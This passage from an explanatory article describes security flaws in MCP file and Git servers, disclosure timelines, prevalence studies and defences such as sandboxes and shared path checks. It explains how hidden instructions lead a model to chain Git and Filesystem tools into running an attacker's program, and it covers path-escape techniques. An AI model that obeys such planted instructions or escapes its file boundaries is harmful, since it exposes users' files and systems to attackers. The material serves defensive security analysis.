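Cyata reported both of these flaws on 24 June 2025, a week before the EscapeRoute patch came out. The next day Anthropic marked the report "informative", which on the reporting platform HackerOne means that no immediate fix is needed. On 6 July Cyata sent a second report with the `git_diff` flaw and a way to run code. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September. The three CVEs, two of which cover flaws from the first report, followed on 17 December. That was 176 days after the first report, compared with 93 days for EscapeRoute.

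### When two permitted tools add up to an attack

Cyata found that a model with access to both the Git server and the Filesystem server could run programs, even though neither server has a tool for doing so.

Git reads settings from files inside each repository, and those settings can name a program, such as a file format converter, for Git to run when it processes certain files. In Cyata's attack, hidden instructions led the model to create a repository in a folder it could write to, add settings with the Filesystem server, and then request a routine Git operation. Git read the settings and ran the attacker's program.

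The model wrote files only in allowed directories, so the path check correctly approved the requests. The July 2025 repair would not have stopped the attack. The attack also did not depend on this file server, since many code editors have their own file-writing tools for the model.

Permission to write in one folder can be dangerous when another program takes instructions from files in that folder. Someone reviewing the Filesystem server alone would have had no reason to object to those writes, because a file does nothing by itself. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* quotes Cyata, which called the Filesystem and Git servers a "toxic combination" and said that each "might look safe in isolation". The Git server, however, was defective even by itself.

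Attackers can also leak data by chaining together harmless tools that have no defects of their own. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, includes such attacks. It lists only threats that someone has demonstrated in a laboratory or in practice.

Removing `git_init` closed the route that Cyata demonstrated, but Git still reads instructions from files, and the Filesystem server can still write files. Cyata advises users to update and to check which servers they run together. Cyata benefits from this advice because it sells a product for overseeing AI agents, but the attack supports the advice. TechRadar reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

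### More repairs to the Git server in 2026

The December repair confined the model to the configured repository but did not check every file named in a tool call. The `git_add` tool, which prepares files for Git to record, accepted paths that led out of the repository through "..". A later request to show the prepared changes then returned the contents of those files. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27735 Detail* (2026), the cause was a Python library that the server used instead of Git's own command-line program. The command-line program rejects such paths, so the maintainers switched to it in version 2026.1.14. GitHub rated the flaw 6.4 ("medium").

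*A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) describes another escape, which came to light in October. A folder inside a repository can contain a small file named `.git` that directs Git to a repository stored elsewhere. Such a file let tool calls read and change a repository outside the permitted one. It works much like a symlink, except that Git, not the operating system, follows it. Resolving the folder's path to its canonical form doesn't reveal the redirection, because the folder is inside the permitted repository.

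Version 2026.10.28 fixed this on the day the advisory appeared, although the project had a policy of no longer accepting vulnerability reports for the reference servers. In the same post, rulestack mentions a separate advisory for a regression in the Filesystem server, meaning a fault that a later change introduced into working code.

The Git server's current README, *Git*, says that the server refuses nested repositories that point outside. It also warns that `--repository` is the only limit the server offers, and that without it a tool call can specify any repository the server process can reach. Yet the README's sample configurations for the code editors VS Code and Zed omit this setting.

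### The same errors in other file servers

Independent programmers have published their own file servers for MCP, and some contain errors like those in EscapeRoute. *CVE-2025-67366* (7 January 2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in a server by the developer sylphxltd. Version 0.5.8 checked a path without first resolving its symlinks, which the operating system then followed when the server opened the file. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.5.

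The `is_path_allowed` function in a server by geekgod382 allowed paths it should have blocked. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7400* (2026), dated 29 April, lists version 1.1.0 as the fix and notes that a working attack was already public.

In September 2026, Eve reported a flaw in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*. The file server refused to read a file through a symlink leading outside the permitted folder, but when Eve ran a text search over the whole folder, it followed the same symlink and returned the file's contents. The server had checked the folder where the search began but not the entries it found along the way.

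Eve, who signs as an "automated security researcher", checked four other file servers and called the problem "not systemic". The official Filesystem server and two of the others recheck every entry during a search, and the fourth isn't presented as confining the model. This is reassuring about the official server, but the check covered only one kind of mistake in a handful of programs.

Agents with built-in file access have had the same kinds of flaws. Anthropic has published advisories for a prefix flaw and a symlink flaw in Claude Code, its coding agent. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites both as background to a much larger survey.

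### How common are they?

In that survey, from October 2026, Huang and colleagues looked for tools that can open files outside the area their description and setup imply. They started with nine public registries and narrowed the field in stages:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Servers catalogued | 21,097 |
| Servers whose source code they scanned with results | 4,292 |
| Servers that the scan flagged | 2,818 |
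| Cases they confirmed by running the tool | 150 |
| Confirmed cases that defeated an existing check | 38 |

A flag means only that a language model found a possible weakness by reading the code. In a hand-labelled sample of 297 findings about defective checks, the classifier was right in 95.3% of the cases it marked as defective. But code can look defective without letting an attacker get a file out.

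To settle that question, the researchers ran the tools. For each one, they inferred which folders it needed for its work, placed a fake credential outside those folders and put a harmless file inside them. They then made three runs:

1. They sent the malicious request with no sandbox. The tool's response had to reveal the fake credential.
2. They sent a request for the harmless file with an operating-system sandbox switched on. The request had to succeed, which showed that the sandbox did not break the tool.
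3. They repeated the malicious request inside the sandbox. The credential had to be missing from the response.

The researchers matched the exact text of the fake credential in 136 of the 150 cases. In the other 14, they used different evidence, such as a file the tool had written. An ordinary path was enough in 144 cases, and the other six required hiding the path in a specially prepared document.

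Of the scan's 10,304 findings, 61.6% concerned a check that an attacker might get past and 36.4% concerned a missing check. But only 38 of the 150 confirmed cases, about a quarter, involved defeating a check. The two totals count different things, since one project can produce many findings. Still, the confirmed cases suggest that the Git server's missing check is a more typical failure than the Filesystem server's faulty one.

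The 150 are individual tools tested against a particular set of permissions, and each of the 2,818 flagged servers can have several such tools. The ratio of the two numbers, about 5%, is therefore not the share of flagged servers that are vulnerable. A flagged server could also drop out because it wouldn't start on the test machine, or because its tool changed files without returning their contents.

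A weaker point is the boundaries, which a language model drafted from each tool's description and setup. Huang and colleagues did not measure how accurate they were. The test would count normal use as an escape if a boundary was too narrow, and miss real escapes if it was too wide. The test also began with the tool call, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could get a model to make that call.

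Huang and colleagues conclude that operating-system isolation "reliably enforces" these boundaries. All 150 attacks failed in the sandbox, but the study counted an attack only if the sandbox stopped it, so the result doesn't measure how often sandboxes fail.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) counted published CVEs. It started with 119 records that mentioned MCP and, after excluding the many in which the letters stood for something else, ended with 24 flaws disclosed by February 2026. Five were path traversal flaws, which let an attacker trick a program into opening a file outside its permitted area.

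He and colleagues rate 87.5% of the 24 as high or critical, which may be too severe. They list all three of Cyata's Git flaws as critical, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GitHub rated them medium and GitLab high. CVE counts also reflect where researchers have looked, as well as where the flaws are.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested servers that anyone can reach over the internet. In July 2026 Padilla confirmed 640 of them, tested 414 and found 68 flaws worth reporting, including some path traversal. The study excludes servers that run on the user's own machine, as the Filesystem server normally does, so its results cannot be applied to Ana's laptop. None of the three studies measures the share of installed file tools whose sandbox an attacker could escape. Measuring that would require a random sample weighted by use.

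### What would have stopped these attacks?

Four common defences would have performed very differently against the 2025 flaws. The comparison assumes that the sandbox allows access only to the directories the user chose and whatever the server needs to run.

| Defence | Prefix flaw | Symlink flaw | Unenforced repository limit | Git and Filesystem combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared path-check library | Stops it | Stops it if the server respects the result | Stops it if the server calls the library | No effect |
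| User approval of each call | Might stop it | Unlikely to stop it | Might stop it | Unlikely to stop it |
| Fewer privileges | Protects files the account can't open | Protects files the account can't open | Protects repositories the account can't open | Limits the damage |
| Operating-system sandbox | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Limits the damage |

**A shared path-check library** saves programmers from writing their own checks. Model Context Protocol's *path_security* documents a function in MCP's Python SDK called `safe_join`. It joins a requested path to a permitted folder, resolves ".." and any symlinks, and then checks whether the result is still inside that folder. It compares whole folder names, which prevents the prefix flaw.

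`safe_join` also handles files that do not exist yet without a separate procedure. The old Filesystem server used a separate procedure for such files and lost its "access denied" signal there. But `safe_join` reports an escape by raising an error, so a server that catches every error and continues could repeat the mistake. The Filesystem server could not have used `safe_join` unchanged, because the server accepts absolute paths and `safe_join` rejects them.

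According to the documentation, the result holds only at the moment of the check, so a check-then-use race remains possible. The library also would not have caught October's nested `.git` file, since only Git follows that kind of redirection.

The Filesystem server is a JavaScript package, and in October 2026 Huang and colleagues found no comparable function in MCP's TypeScript kit. They attribute the many flawed checks in JavaScript and TypeScript servers to this gap, which is plausible, but their data do not test it. A library function also helps only programmers who call it, and Python servers produced 53.8% of the findings in which a check was missing entirely.

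**User approval** depends on what the user can see. A careful user might notice an unfamiliar folder name or the wrong repository, but the symlink flaw gave no such clue, and each step of the combined attack could pass for normal programming work. Shen and colleagues also list "consent fatigue" as a threat, in which people who face many requests begin to approve them out of habit. Approving a call also doesn't limit what the server can open.

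**Reducing privileges** works best when the server has its own account. Running it under the user's ordinary account would have protected `/etc/sudoers` but not Ana's tax records. If it had run under a separate account that could open only her project folder, the operating system would have blocked access to both. The program in the combined attack would still have run, but with fewer privileges.

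**An operating-system sandbox** gives the strongest protection against escapes because it doesn't depend on the server's own check. Huang and colleagues tested one against the old `git_add` flaw on a Mac. The tool revealed the fake credential without the sandbox, but with it, the operating system denied access to that file and staging a permitted file still worked. A sandbox can also stop a check-then-use race from reaching a forbidden file, because the system applies its rules when the program opens the file.

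A sandbox does not protect the files inside it. In the combined attack, both the settings and the repository could be in a permitted folder, so Git might still run the attacker's program. The program could read or damage anything the sandbox allowed, and send data out if the sandbox permitted network access. A July 2026 report on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, showed that isolation layers can also fail.

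Someone also has to decide what the sandbox should allow. Huang and colleagues propose that each tool declare which files it needs to read and write, so that the client can show the list to the user and enforce it. Ana's approval would then actually limit the server. The declarations would need review, since a careless or malicious developer could request access to the whole disk.
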